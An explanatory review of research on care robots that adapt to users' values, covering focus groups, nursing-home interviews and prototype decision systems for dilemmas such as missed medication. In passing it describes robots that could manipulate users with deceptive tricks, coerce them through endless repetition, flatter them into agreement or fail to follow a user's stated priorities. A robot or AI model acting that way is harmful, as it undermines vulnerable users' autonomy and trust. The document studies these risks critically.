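Participants mostly treated these as practical disputes to settle. Older people looked for compromises, such as letting Frank try the forum once. Paid carers talked about negotiating, for instance over when Marie should walk, so that she would not miss a favourite television programme. Relatives relied more on persuasion. One participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum. This may be a kind trick when a daughter plays it on her father, but a robot programmed to do it would be manipulating Frank on somebody else's behalf.

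If no compromise worked, older participants tended to think that the user's wishes should prevail, and relatives expected to give way. Paid carers conceded less. One would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home unless he accepted the fall alerts. That may be true, since carers have little time and other clients, but if Louis agrees under this threat, his agreement is weak evidence of what he values.

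People also reasoned from the robot's role. They thought a robot servant should do as it is told, but that a robot nurse perhaps should not offer a game of poker, because a human nurse would not suggest one. Others assumed Marie had agreed to have the robot and therefore had to put up with its reminders. Draper and Sorell build on this by proposing an individual agreement before the robot arrives, with a trial period and normally a veto over who receives the user's data. Such an agreement would have helped Ruth, whose robot sends her daughter Helen a summary every evening, because it would have recorded what Ruth accepted. Somebody would still have to go over it with her again as her memory declined.

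The main exception to prioritising autonomy was when Louis fell. The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help even if he had told it not to. Participants would first give him time to get up, and one paid carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and perhaps whom it called, but he could not turn the alert off.

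This is one of the more useful ideas from the groups. The user's values adjust the details of the safeguard but do not decide whether it exists, so Louis has some say without being left on a cold floor all night. However, participants did not agree on when the alarm should become compulsory, and Louis is a competent adult who has said no. Some participants found it incongruous that a robot carer could be present and do nothing, which explains their discomfort but does little to justify overriding his refusal.

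Few participants wanted to extend the exception to health in general. Most accepted reminders about prescribed medicine, but a robot that tried to stop its user smoking, drinking or eating badly was more controversial. Participants generally disapproved of using a robot to reform Nina's manners. They also worried that a robot, which never tires, could coerce its user by repeating a request until the user gave in. They would accept a good deal of coaxing from a human carer, but they doubted that a robot could negotiate. That doubt is partly out of date, because a robot with a current language model can hold that kind of conversation, but this also makes the worry about tireless pressure more serious.

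One paid carer liked the idea that patients could not cheat if a robot sent their measurements straight to the doctor. Draper and Sorell disagree because patients without robots can be less than truthful with their doctors, and they think Marie should not lose that freedom just because she needs a robot.

The groups' support for the six values is weaker than it appears, because Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to bring out tensions among those values and then searched the transcripts for them. A conversation about Louis's falls will prompt remarks about safety and autonomy whatever else people care about. Draper and Sorell acknowledge that the stories almost certainly biased the results, and that a robot that expressed affection might have prompted other values. The finding about falls is more convincing because participants departed from the order of values the researchers had proposed.

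### A robot that fetches residents for therapy

Zhong and Schmiedel studied one planned robot in a Swiss nursing home. It would find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, accompany them to the therapy room and hand them over. The participants were 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders.

In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, people first said what they considered important at each stage of the job. They then looked at 14 cards, each naming and defining a value, and chose the three that mattered most for each task. The values included autonomy, privacy, safety, courtesy and curiosity. The researchers also held two focus groups, in one of which three residents watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions. The researchers identified eight values that were not on the cards, such as individuality and collaboration, bringing the total to 22.

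Competence received the most mentions, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy lower down. Yet all the groups agreed that a resident may refuse therapy, even if it would do them good. As one relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that autonomy received fewer mentions because it came up mainly when a resident refused to go, while safety mattered throughout the journey. A designer who weighted a robot's value profile by such counts would therefore get the priorities wrong.

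The agreement about refusal was conditional, since every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before giving up. A therapist explained that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could sense when another sentence or two might help and when it would be useless. Caregivers and therapists also wanted to know about refusals so that they could step in, which may mean that a resident who has refused the robot has to refuse a nurse as well.

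The exception for safety concerned the trip back from therapy, because some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. Caregivers objected that some residents cannot judge the danger, and one said that safety comes first in such cases. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. This seems sensible for someone who is a little unsteady, but for someone who gets lost it works only if a staff member is free to come.

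One resident wanted to walk back alone to avoid burdening the robot too much. A robot might record this as a wish for independence, but it may be an adaptive preference that reflects a lifelong habit of not being a nuisance. Staff could explain that the robot does not get tired, then ask the resident again.

Calmness was a less expected value. All the groups wanted the robot to be calm, because haste could overwhelm or frighten frail people. One caregiver said that the robot should respond slowly and stick to one activity at a time, and most residents wanted it to notice whether they felt like talking. They also wanted it to overtake them in the corridor on the left, at a suitable speed and with a signal. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that a robot running a quiz might not need to be so calm. But calmness is a good default in a nursing home, since a resident who wants a livelier robot loses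 little by having to ask for one. Collaboration mattered mainly to staff, who wanted the robot to report problems and were willing to help it in return, for example by dressing a resident before the walk.

Residents differed about privacy. One was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. A robot can easily learn to do both, and value adaptation works best for differences like this.

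It is harder to decide what the robot should keep confidential. One resident was convinced that anything said to the robot would remain confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition. That exception could cover most of what a lonely person would confide. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot ask for consent before telling staff that someone feels unwell.

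All the relatives disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family, even for small talk. A woman's stories about her children are partly about their private lives, so her value profile alone cannot determine what the robot may remember and repeat.

### Disagreements among professionals

Zhong and Schmiedel report that the study by Kim and colleagues presented two dilemmas and asked participants to assess dignity, control, autonomy and privacy in each. Medical staff and caregivers disagreed about the bathroom camera, but they reached similar decisions about an older person who does not take their medicine despite the robot's reminders.

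The difference may arise because a missed dose usually leaves time for a conversation, whereas a person who has fallen in the bathroom may need help at once. Caregivers may also expect to be blamed if nobody notices the fall. Because staff disagree, a care home that consulted only its medical staff about cameras could end up with a different safeguard from one that consulted only its caregivers.

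People less directly involved in care may have different priorities again. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, experts from the care-service and care-robot industries ranked ten values that caregivers and care recipients had raised in focus groups. They rated technological innovation and benefits for labour and health highest, and autonomy lower. Sorell and Draper's framework has almost the opposite emphasis. A manufacturer that bases its default settings on industry experts' priorities may build in a ranking that many of its users would reject.

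### A checklist for designers

In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) extracted ethical points from 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and private homes, then revised the results with a few experts in the ethics of technology. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare.

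Each topic counts either for or against a robot. Under connectedness, for example, companionship is a benefit and replacing human contact is a concern. Under virtue, one worry is that people who are unkind to robots will become unkind to other people. Nina's daughter could use this as an argument, and the focus groups' objections do not fully address it. Welfare has no negative topics. Abbo and colleagues suspect this is because people do not yet think social robots are capable enough to do much harm, and expect that to change.

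The list also separates two things that the word "autonomy" often covers. Abbo and colleagues use "agency" for physical freedom, including freedom from constraint by the robot, which a robot would threaten by blocking a doorway. They use "autonomy" for freedom of thought, which a robot would threaten by flattering its user into staying at home. The two need different safeguards because an engineer can test whether a robot blocks a door, but subtle influence is much harder to detect.

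This list does not independently confirm Sorell and Draper's six values, because the report on their focus groups is one of the 43 papers. All 43 papers also came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe.

Abbo and colleagues turned the list into the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction. Researchers enter who will use a robot, where and why, then work through the topics one at a time, each with a definition, some questions and links to relevant papers. The tool then displays all the answers together. Of 46 people recruited for a pilot study, 20 finished it. They applied the tool to two invented scenarios, and the whole test took 70 minutes on average.

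These participants gave an average of 4.10 out of 5 to the statement that the tool made them think about things they had not considered before, but only 2.90 to the statement that they would use it in their own future studies. Half of them were bachelor's or master's students, and nobody worked through the scenarios without the tool, so the pilot cannot show how much it added. A checklist like this can remind a designer to ask about visitors' privacy, but the designer would still need to learn how much Ruth cares about her own privacy and what she would give up for it.

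### The same value in different countries

Healthcare workers in different countries may use the same word for different concerns. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people who had worked in healthcare or were affiliated with it, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico or Chile. Each person watched short videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or assisted with walking. Most of this is physical or clinical work, so the survey provides little evidence about companionship or coaching.

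Both groups raised fairness, but participants in the United States tended to mean biased algorithms and data, while those in Mexico and Chile mostly meant who could afford a robot. Participants also differed about dignity. Some thought that patients might feel a loss of dignity if a machine moved them, but others thought that a machine could spare them the embarrassment of being exposed in front of another person. A value profile that recorded only how highly a person ranks each value would miss these differences and give the robot too little information to act on, so it also needs to record what each value means to that person.

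The survey also found much higher approval of the walking robot than intention to use it. On a seven-point scale, the robot's overall rating averaged 6.07 in the United States and 6.59 in Mexico and Chile, while intention to use it within the next year or two averaged 4.34 and 3.55, respectively. Respondents in Mexico and Chile therefore liked the robot more but were less likely to expect to use it, perhaps because of the cost and unequal access they often mentioned.

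Most of the differences in the ratings were small. Londoño and colleagues also combined participants from Mexico and Chile into one group, which answered in Spanish, while the American group answered in English. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of culture from that of language, or show how Mexicans differ from Chileans.

### Imagined robots and stated values

A study of five residents can show that people disagree about whether a robot should wait at the door, but not how common each view is. Draper and Sorell had 123 participants, which is large for a focus group study, but they too decline to count opinions or generalise from them. Small studies like these are useful for finding conflicts that designers have overlooked, but they are a poor basis for default settings that will affect thousands of people.

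Most participants were judging a robot from a story, a video or a short demonstration, and a bigger sample would not fix that. Someone may fear nagging that a well-designed robot would never do, or approve of a fall sensor without considering what it is like to live with one that listens. Participants also give up nothing by choosing a card marked "privacy". A man might pick it in an interview and then leave the robot's microphone on for months because switching it off is a bother. This would not prove that he had been wrong about his values, since people often neglect things they care about. But a robot that relied on the interview would treat him differently from one that relied on his habits, and neither source is obviously better.

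Draper and Sorell's proposed trial period could help here. They suggest also taking the robot away for a while, so that people can compare life with and without it before they decide. People would then be answering from experience, although someone who had grown attached to the robot might find its removal unkind.

### Speaking for people who are hard to interview

Very young children and many people with advanced dementia cannot follow interview questions for half an hour and explain their reasons, so researchers often ask other people instead. On robots in dementia care, Zhong and Schmiedel cite a study by Wangmo and colleagues that asked only healthcare researchers and professionals, and one by Hung and colleagues that also included older adults and families. Both studies found concern about privacy, justice and the loss of human connection. In the survey by Londoño and colleagues, participants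 in both groups were frequently sceptical about robots for psychiatric patients and children, who might not understand the robot and might be frightened by it. This is a reasonable warning from people with experience of healthcare, but the survey did not include the patients and children themselves.

Some evidence suggests that proxies misjudge the people they speak for. In the focus groups that Draper and Sorell analysed, relatives and paid carers tended to expect older people to have difficulty accepting a robot. The older participants did not question the robot's presence and talked about what they would like or dislike it to do. A manufacturer that asked only the carers might have tried to overcome resistance that the older participants did not show.

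Proxies also have their own interests. Residents in the Swiss nursing home associated respect with recognition of their rights, while two of the three relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, politely, so that residents would follow it. Caregivers who opposed letting residents walk back alone were worried about accidents, but they also had to search for anyone who went missing. These concerns are legitimate, but a robot should not store them as the residents' values.

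If Helen says her mother would want her to know about a bad night, Ruth's profile should record this as Helen's opinion, with the date. Staff can compare it with what Ruth says on a clear morning and with what she used to say before her illness. They can also watch how Ruth behaves. If she stops talking whenever the robot comes into the room, they may learn more from that than from another interview with Helen.

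## Prototype robots that adjust to a user's values

Interviews may show that Ruth values her privacy and that her nurse worries about her pills, but her robot still needs a procedure for choosing what to do when she misses one. Researchers have proposed several procedures, which differ mainly in whether the robot follows the judgement of ethicists, a professional carer or the user.

### The medication dilemma

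In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) describe a case they call the medication dilemma, which they take from earlier work by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. A robot reminds a resident to take a tablet. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the tablet is still there. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, log it for someone to read later in the week, or remind the resident again.

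Reporting a missed dose is best for the resident's health, but it interferes with what may have been a deliberate choice. Logging it respects that choice, but the resident goes without the medicine. Another reminder is a temporary compromise, because if the resident keeps refusing, continued reminders amount to letting them miss the dose.

The invented scores below show how a robot could use a value profile to decide, using the same kind of weighted sum as the earlier skipped-pill example.

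| Action | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to staff | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.48 | **0.32** |
| Log only | −0.6 | 0.5 | **0.28** | −0.27 |
| Remind again | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The robot logs the missed tablet when the weights are 0.2 on wellbeing and 0.8 on autonomy, and reports it when they are 0.7 and 0.3. If the two weights always add up to 1, the robot reminds the resident again when the wellbeing weight is between about 0.31 and 0.64. It would therefore treat two people with wellbeing weights of 0.60 and 0.66 differently, though hardly anybody could state their values that precisely.

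The scores matter as much as the weights. Missing a dose of insulin harms wellbeing far more than missing a vitamin pill, but the user's value profile doesn't contain such medical facts, so someone else has to supply them.

### A principle learned from ethicists

The Andersons' eldercare robot has no value profile. It responds to circumstances and treats everyone in the same circumstances alike. In Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the starting point is a list of duties, such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each duty is binding unless another outweighs it. The method then works as follows:

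1. Ethicists consider particular cases, score how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and agree which action is right.
2. A computer program looks for a general principle that fits all their verdicts.
3. The robot uses the principle to rank the actions open to it and takes the one at the top.
4. It ranks them again as circumstances change.

Suppose a resident refuses to take a tablet. Saying nothing to the nurse in charge violates the duty to prevent harm by one degree and satisfies the duty to respect autonomy by one degree, so it scores (−1, 1). Telling the nurse scores (1, −1). If the ethicists judge that telling is right, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and gets (2, −2), which means that telling is two degrees better at preventing harm and two degrees worse at respecting autonomy.

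From cases like this, the program learned when a robot should notify a nurse about refused medicine. It should do so if any of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least 1 degree better at preventing harm.
- Notifying is at least 3 degrees better at doing good.
- Notifying is at most 1 degree worse on harm, 3 degrees worse on doing good and 1 degree worse on autonomy.

In the example, notifying the nurse is two degrees better on harm, so the robot does it. The last condition is odd because, taken literally, it would have the robot notify the nurse even when that was somewhat worse on all three duties, though such a case may never arise. But people can read this principle and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network.

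Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with an imagined care-home robot called ETHEL. A resident deep in conversation says he will take his tablet later, and ETHEL accepts this. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. He ignores the reminder, so ETHEL tells a nurse. Telling a nurse is sensible for most people, but ETHEL would do the same for a man who would rather put up with the pain and finish his conversation.

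The Andersons put a prototype on a NAO robot and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. To check the principles, they asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four areas. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the system's. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist and 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, which makes the result less impressive.

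In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expect ethicists to agree often enough for the method to work, because they think people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. Even if they are right, ethicists can agree about a case while the people who live with the robot disagree. In the Swiss nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied, residents and caregivers disagreed even about whether residents should walk back from therapy alone.

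### Misselhorn's objections and hybrid design

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, has three objections to the Andersons' method:

- **It relies on ethics experts.** Besides being paternalistic, this assumes that some people are experts in ethics, although it is unclear what would make them so. The direct way to learn what matters to the people affected is to ask them.
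- **Its principles are too coarse.** Autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm do not separate physical health from mental wellbeing, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of data.
- **It is inflexible.** The program learns general rules, but these stay the same for every user.

The Andersons can most easily answer the complaint about coarseness, because their software allows different duties for different settings. One version for the NAO robot used seven duties, including one to prevent long periods of immobility. Making the robot respond to individuals would take a bigger change, because the procedure doesn't include consulting them.

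Misselhorn instead proposes a hybrid approach in which the designers fix a list of relevant values and the robot learns how its user weighs them. Researchers would first interview care recipients about what matters to them, then discuss the answers in focus groups to avoid simply recording adaptive preferences. They would then write everyday scenarios in which the values conflict. In one, the user has not moved for some time, and the question is how often and how insistently the robot should intervene. In another, the robot could monitor the user's health constantly and send the results to a hospital, but the user would lose some privacy.

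In a training phase, a new user would choose among options in these scenarios, most simply on a screen. The robot would infer a value profile from these choices and apply it to new situations. Someone who ranked autonomy highly and was not very worried about accidents would get less obtrusive interventions. The user could also judge the robot's decisions afterwards, and the robot would keep revising the profile.

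The later judgements are probably better evidence than the training, because choosing an option in a story has no consequences for the user. But people can only judge decisions they know about. A woman who does not know that the robot sent her blood pressure to the hospital cannot object, so the robot would have to tell her.

Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who can still decide for themselves, so it leaves out the values of relatives and carers. In 2019, nobody had yet built the system.

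### A morality menu for Lio

Oliver Bendel's "morality menu" lets users set a robot's behaviour directly, so the robot doesn't have to infer their values. A team at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland first made one for a chatbot in 2019 and 2020. *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* (Robophilosophy, 2022) describes the version that Marc Heimann then developed, under Bendel's supervision, for care robots like Lio, a padded arm on wheels. The patient switches functions on or off with sliders, which are grouped into three categories.

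The menu suits concrete differences between users, such as whether a robot should wait for permission before entering a room. Patients could set this with a slider in seconds. They can also see and undo their choices, whereas a hidden profile may be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

However, the patient can choose only among the functions that the designers included. With an on-off switch for reporting missed medicine, the patient also cannot ask the robot to "tell the nurse about my heart tablets but not my sleeping pills". Designers could add a slider for every exception, but a frail person would soon face a long and tiring menu.

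Robophilosophy states that the sliders support patients' autonomy and ensure their wellbeing. The sliders plausibly support the autonomy of a patient who understands the choices, but they don't ensure wellbeing, because that patient could still switch off something they need. Heimann's prototype was meant to help Lio's maker, F&P Robotics, decide what to adopt, and tests in care facilities were still to come.

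### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur combine fixed rules, a carer's judgement and adjustable settings. They draw on virtue ethics, a tradition that judges people mainly by their character, and they call the settings the robot's character. The software is an ethical governor, a layer that checks each possible action before the robot takes it. In the medication dilemma, it works like this:

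1. It checks the action against two rules. The robot must obey the resident, and it must report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine.
2. It scores the action's effects on the resident's autonomy and wellbeing.
3. It finds the three most similar cases in a case base. A practitioner with over ten years' experience in care facilities had judged whether the action in each case was acceptable and which value that judgement served.
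4. If the practitioner's judgements and the rules disagree, it uses the settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk to decide whether the robot may depart from the rules.

Obeying the resident scores 1 for autonomy, logging scores 0.5 and reporting scores −0.7. Each further reminder lowers the autonomy score by another 0.1, so the seventh scores the same as reporting. The wellbeing score is lower for more important medicines and falls as the resident misses more doses.

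The settings act as limits. Suppose the practitioner favours logging for the sake of autonomy, although the rules require a report. The robot may log only if this does not harm wellbeing too much. With a wellbeing setting of C, the lowest acceptable wellbeing score is (C − 10)/10, or −0.1 for a setting of 9 and −0.8 for a setting of 2. No gain in autonomy can make up for a score below this limit, whereas a large enough gain could in a weighted sum.

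Ramanayake and Nallur simulated six versions of the dilemma, varying the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. The simulated resident kept postponing and acknowledging reminders but never took the medicine. The table shows what the robot did in five of the six versions when given four different characters.

| Medicine and doses already missed | High autonomy, very low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | High wellbeing, high risk |
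|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none missed | Keeps reminding | Reminds again, then logs | Reminds again, then logs | Reminds again, then reports |
| Painkiller, two missed | Keeps reminding | Reminds once more, then logs | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood-pressure medicine, two missed | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin, none or two missed | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

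The settings made no difference in the bottom two rows because the practitioner agreed with the rule that the robot should report. This is reassuring for insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal. But it also means that the practitioner's opinion limits how far anyone can adjust the robot, even when a resident has a considered reason to refuse blood-pressure tablets.

The robot set to high autonomy and very low risk behaved worst with the painkiller. Logging was too risky under its settings, so it kept nagging the resident with reminders, even though one of those settings was meant to favour autonomy. Participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups feared that this kind of tireless repetition would wear people down.

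Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged about 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2, which one ethicist gave the moderate robot for continuing to ask about the painkiller after two missed doses. The same ethicist gave the very cautious robot a 3 for the same behaviour in the same case.

The ethicists had to consider each robot's character along with its rules and the practitioner's opinion, which makes the difference less surprising. One ethicist gave the two autonomy-focused robots lower ratings for reporting two missed doses of the blood-pressure medicine, because the ethicist expected robots with that character to override the practitioner. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, and a high score does not show that it treated the resident well.

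Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that they simplified the dilemma and the environment, and that the robot is not ready for real use. They also point out that the robot cannot be set to report a missed painkiller at once but only log a missed blood-pressure tablet. A woman might want this setting if pain makes her miserable and she welcomes help with it, but the blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy and she wants to decide about those herself.

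Another weakness of the autonomy scores is that they treat a missed dose as the resident's decision, and so count logging it as respect for that decision. But Ruth may believe that she has already taken her tablet. The robot should find out whether she meant to miss the dose before it applies anybody's values, and asking "Did you decide not to take this one?" would often help.

### A value model for talking with children

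*Contextualised Value Model* (Saveur, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, presents a way for a NAO robot to learn a person's values through conversation. The work is part of a project on the health and wellbeing of Dutch primary school children. The robot describes a situation, such as friends going to a party the night before a test, and asks what the child would do. Choosing to study counts towards the value of achievement, and choosing the party counts towards pleasure. The robot then asks for the child's reasons.

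The model covers five values (conformity, achievement, pleasure, self-direction and benevolence) and keeps separate weights for home, school and time with friends. A value gains 1 point for each choice the child makes that expresses it and 0.25 for each choice that expresses a related value. If two values tie, each relevant keyword in the child's reasons adds 0.1. The robot divides the totals by the number of situations discussed, which does not change their ranking.

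Suppose a child makes one choice that expresses benevolence and another that expresses conformity. The two values are related, so each gets 1.25 points. The child explains the benevolent choice with "I like to help people" but says "I don't know" about the other, which raises benevolence to 1.35 and leaves conformity at 1.25. This tie-break favours values that people can put into words, so it disadvantages a shy child and would disadvantage an adult who has lost speech after a stroke even more.

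The robot uses the profile to start a discussion, not to decide what to do for the child. It might ask why having fun matters more with friends than at school, or what the child's parents would do. This suits a child whose values are still forming, because the child can disagree with the profile. The robot's choice of questions can still influence the child, so parents and teachers should know what it asks.

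Saveur tested the model on 54 adults aged 18 to 81, over three sessions each. Speech recognition had failed in pilot tests, so a researcher in the room typed in the participants' answers. For 28 people, the robot used what it had learned about them, while for the other 26 it used a random model. At the end, everyone saw two charts of their supposed values, one showing the robot's model and the other a shuffled version, and chose the one that fitted better. In the first group, 27 of 28 chose the robot's model, compared with 12 of 26 in the second, which is about what guessing would produce.

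The robot had clearly learned something, although a shuffled chart is a weak comparison. The first group also found the conversations more relevant, but they did not like the robot significantly more or become significantly more aware of their values. Some participants complained that it focused on a single value too quickly. It is not yet known whether children would recognise themselves in such a chart.

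The separate weights for each setting seem worthwhile. Conformity mattered more at school than at home or with friends, while self-direction mattered most with friends. A care-home resident might likewise want privacy in the bedroom and company in the lounge, and a single ranking of values would not suit both rooms.

### Language models as judges of value

A language model could interpret ordinary remarks and behaviour without prepared scenarios. *Values in Social Robots*, by Abbo and Belpaeme, sets out a plan from around 2025 for a home robot that would do this. Its software would have three levels. The lowest would handle sensors and movement, and the middle would combine information and control the robot's actions. The highest, which would include a language model, would work out what the user values and adjust the robot's behaviour.

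This robot would store values as written descriptions instead of numbers. An entry might read, "Ruth does not mind Helen knowing what she eats, but wants to tell her about visitors herself". This is much more detailed than a privacy weight of 0.7, and Ruth or a nurse could read it and correct it. But people cannot reliably check a language model's reasoning, so nobody could be sure how the description led to a particular action. Abbo and Belpaeme are considering a formal model as an alternative, and also want to reduce language models' bias towards Western values.

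Their group has since tried part of the idea on a wheeled robot that acted as a vacuum cleaner in a living room. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) had the language model GPT-4o examine pictures from the robot's camera and decide whether to start cleaning. The robot put off cleaning while someone watched a film, but started when the person was only using a phone. It also waited when a dog was moving nearby, since the noise might frighten the dog.

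These are reasonable decisions, but Abbo and colleagues only observed a few situations and did not measure how often the robot got them right. The robot also had to photograph the home to learn what people cared about, which is a problem if they care about privacy. Running the model on a computer in the home would help.

A user can also tell a language model which value to put first, but the model may not comply. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models used in robotics that work with both images and text on artificial pictures of household conflicts. In one picture, water has spilled in the hallway while a woman sits crying against the wall, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom favoured privacy.

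Han and colleagues then told the models to put a particular value first. When that value conflicted with a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action only 13.4 to 24.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. If Ruth asked a robot running one of these models to put her privacy first, it might well behave as before. Extra training on such cases raised one model's score from 18% to 78%, so the problem is at least partly fixable. Most of the ten models were also much smaller than the best models of 2026, which may follow such instructions far better.

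### Tests with real users in 2026

Robots that personalise their activities are now working with people who have dementia. *Co-STAR* (2026) reports a one-week home test of an autonomous robot that delivers cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses structured conversation and activities. A larger trial lasting several months is planned. *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (2026) analyses recordings of people with dementia in such sessions, partly to examine whether personalised prompts keep them talking. In *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026), caregivers at several dementia-care sites help choose the content of a robot's exercises.

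These systems adapt what a robot talks about, and they handle real homes and real speech better than the value-adapting prototypes do. But a robot can store all of Ruth's favourite songs and still have no way to decide whether to tell Helen that one of them made Ruth cry. There seems to be no comparable test of a robot that changes its priorities to match a vulnerable user's values.

Work on such priorities still relies largely on simulation. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to choose which of several users to help first. Each user's profile ranks possible reasons for priority from 1 to 5. Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs the bathroom, while Bob is elderly and wants to go to the pharmacy. Under Alice's ranks, she gets 4 + 3 =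 7 points and Bob gets 2. Under Bob's ranks, she gets 5 + 3 = 8 and he gets 4. Both profiles favour Alice, so the robot helps her first.

A robot in a care-home lounge would face similar choices. But Reichert and colleagues recognise that users score points only for needs they disclose. A resident too embarrassed to mention incontinence might therefore wait longer than one who talks freely about a bad knee.

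### Errors in a value profile

A robot can ask about values directly, infer them from choices or remarks, or start from a default and adjust it after feedback. Each method can go wrong. For example, a man who refuses to let the robot monitor his sleep may value privacy, but he may also find the sensor uncomfortable or suspect that his son will use the data to move him into a care home. A robot that records only his refusal may draw the wrong conclusion about his values.

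Asking more questions would help, but the number needed rises quickly as values are added. Comparing every pair of 5 values takes 10 questions, or 30 if the robot asks separately about three settings. Comparing every pair of the 22 values that Zhong and Schmiedel identified would take 231. Few frail people would answer that many questions, so a practical profile has to leave out some comparisons or guess their results.

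Feedback is also selective, because polite or tired users may not correct a robot they disagree with. A robot that treats their silence as approval will grow more confident in its mistake. It would be better for the robot to ask the user when two actions have nearly equal scores. In the worked example, a user with a wellbeing weight of 0.64 is almost exactly at the threshold between another reminder and a report, so the robot should ask which they would prefer. This question is also easier to answer than an abstract one about autonomy.

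### Values that change with illness

Misselhorn notes that people value different capabilities at different stages of life, and that those who are not yet old find it hard to anticipate how their values will change. A profile of a user's values made in the first year of retirement may therefore be wrong fifteen years later. Constantly updating the profile addresses this, but also makes the robot respond to the user's temporary states.

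Suppose, in another invented example, that Ruth has a wellbeing weight of 0.8 and an autonomy weight of 0.2, so her robot reports missed tablets. An infection then leaves her confused and suspicious, and each day she behaves as if the weights were reversed. After three days, a robot that moves its estimate halfway towards each day's evidence would stop reporting missed tablets and only log them, just when she most needs someone to notice. A robot that moves a tenth of the way would take seventeen days to do so.

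Revising a resident's profile slowly is safer during an infection, but unfair to someone who has recovered from depression and really wants to manage alone. If the robot detects a large, sudden change in a resident's preferences, it should ask a member of staff to visit and keep using the old profile until somebody has talked to her. Staff should also keep dated copies of earlier profiles as evidence of what she wanted before she became ill.

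### Who holds the settings

Misselhorn would leave the profile up to the user, and Bendel's sliders are for the patient to use. But Ramanayake and Nallur describe a care facility choosing the robot's character to suit its own ethical requirements. Two residents with opposite values could then get robots with the same character, and the case base would reflect the opinions of whichever practitioner filled it. The software doesn't prevent a facility from choosing different settings for each resident, but staff would have to find the time to do it well.

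*Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, by Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, argues that a companion robot should base its decisions on the user's values but also follow the doctor's care plan. The robot should reason about whether health takes priority over the user's free will and explain its choice. But it can only reason from priorities that somebody has given it, and if those are the doctor's, the patient may not share them even after hearing the explanation.

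The people who control the settings may have motives other than following the user's values. In the medication dilemma, giving autonomy more weight usually means fewer reports for staff to deal with. A manager short of night staff therefore has a reason to increase that weight and can justify the change as respect for residents. An anxious daughter may want it lowered so that the robot reports more often.

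People with good intentions may also misread the numbers. In Ramanayake and Nallur's formula, a risk setting of 10 allows a risk of 1.0, but a setting of 5 allows only 0.23. A nurse who chose 5, expecting half the maximum risk, would get a much more cautious robot than intended.

The robot should record the date of each change and the name of the person who made it, and tell the resident in plain words what will be different. Ruth can understand and object to "From tonight I will tell the nurse if you miss your tablet," even if she couldn't make sense of a screen of sliders.

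## Prototype limits on what an adaptive robot may do

A robot can learn its user's values well and still do harm. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research and a series of workshops to describe how. A companion robot that learns which replies please its user may come to agree with everything. If it keeps offering what the user chose before, it narrows what they see and do, and its records then seem to confirm that they want nothing else. A robot that anticipates every need can leave its user less able to manage alone. A robot can also combine what it sees and hears over many weeks to infer an illness or a low mood that the user never mentioned.

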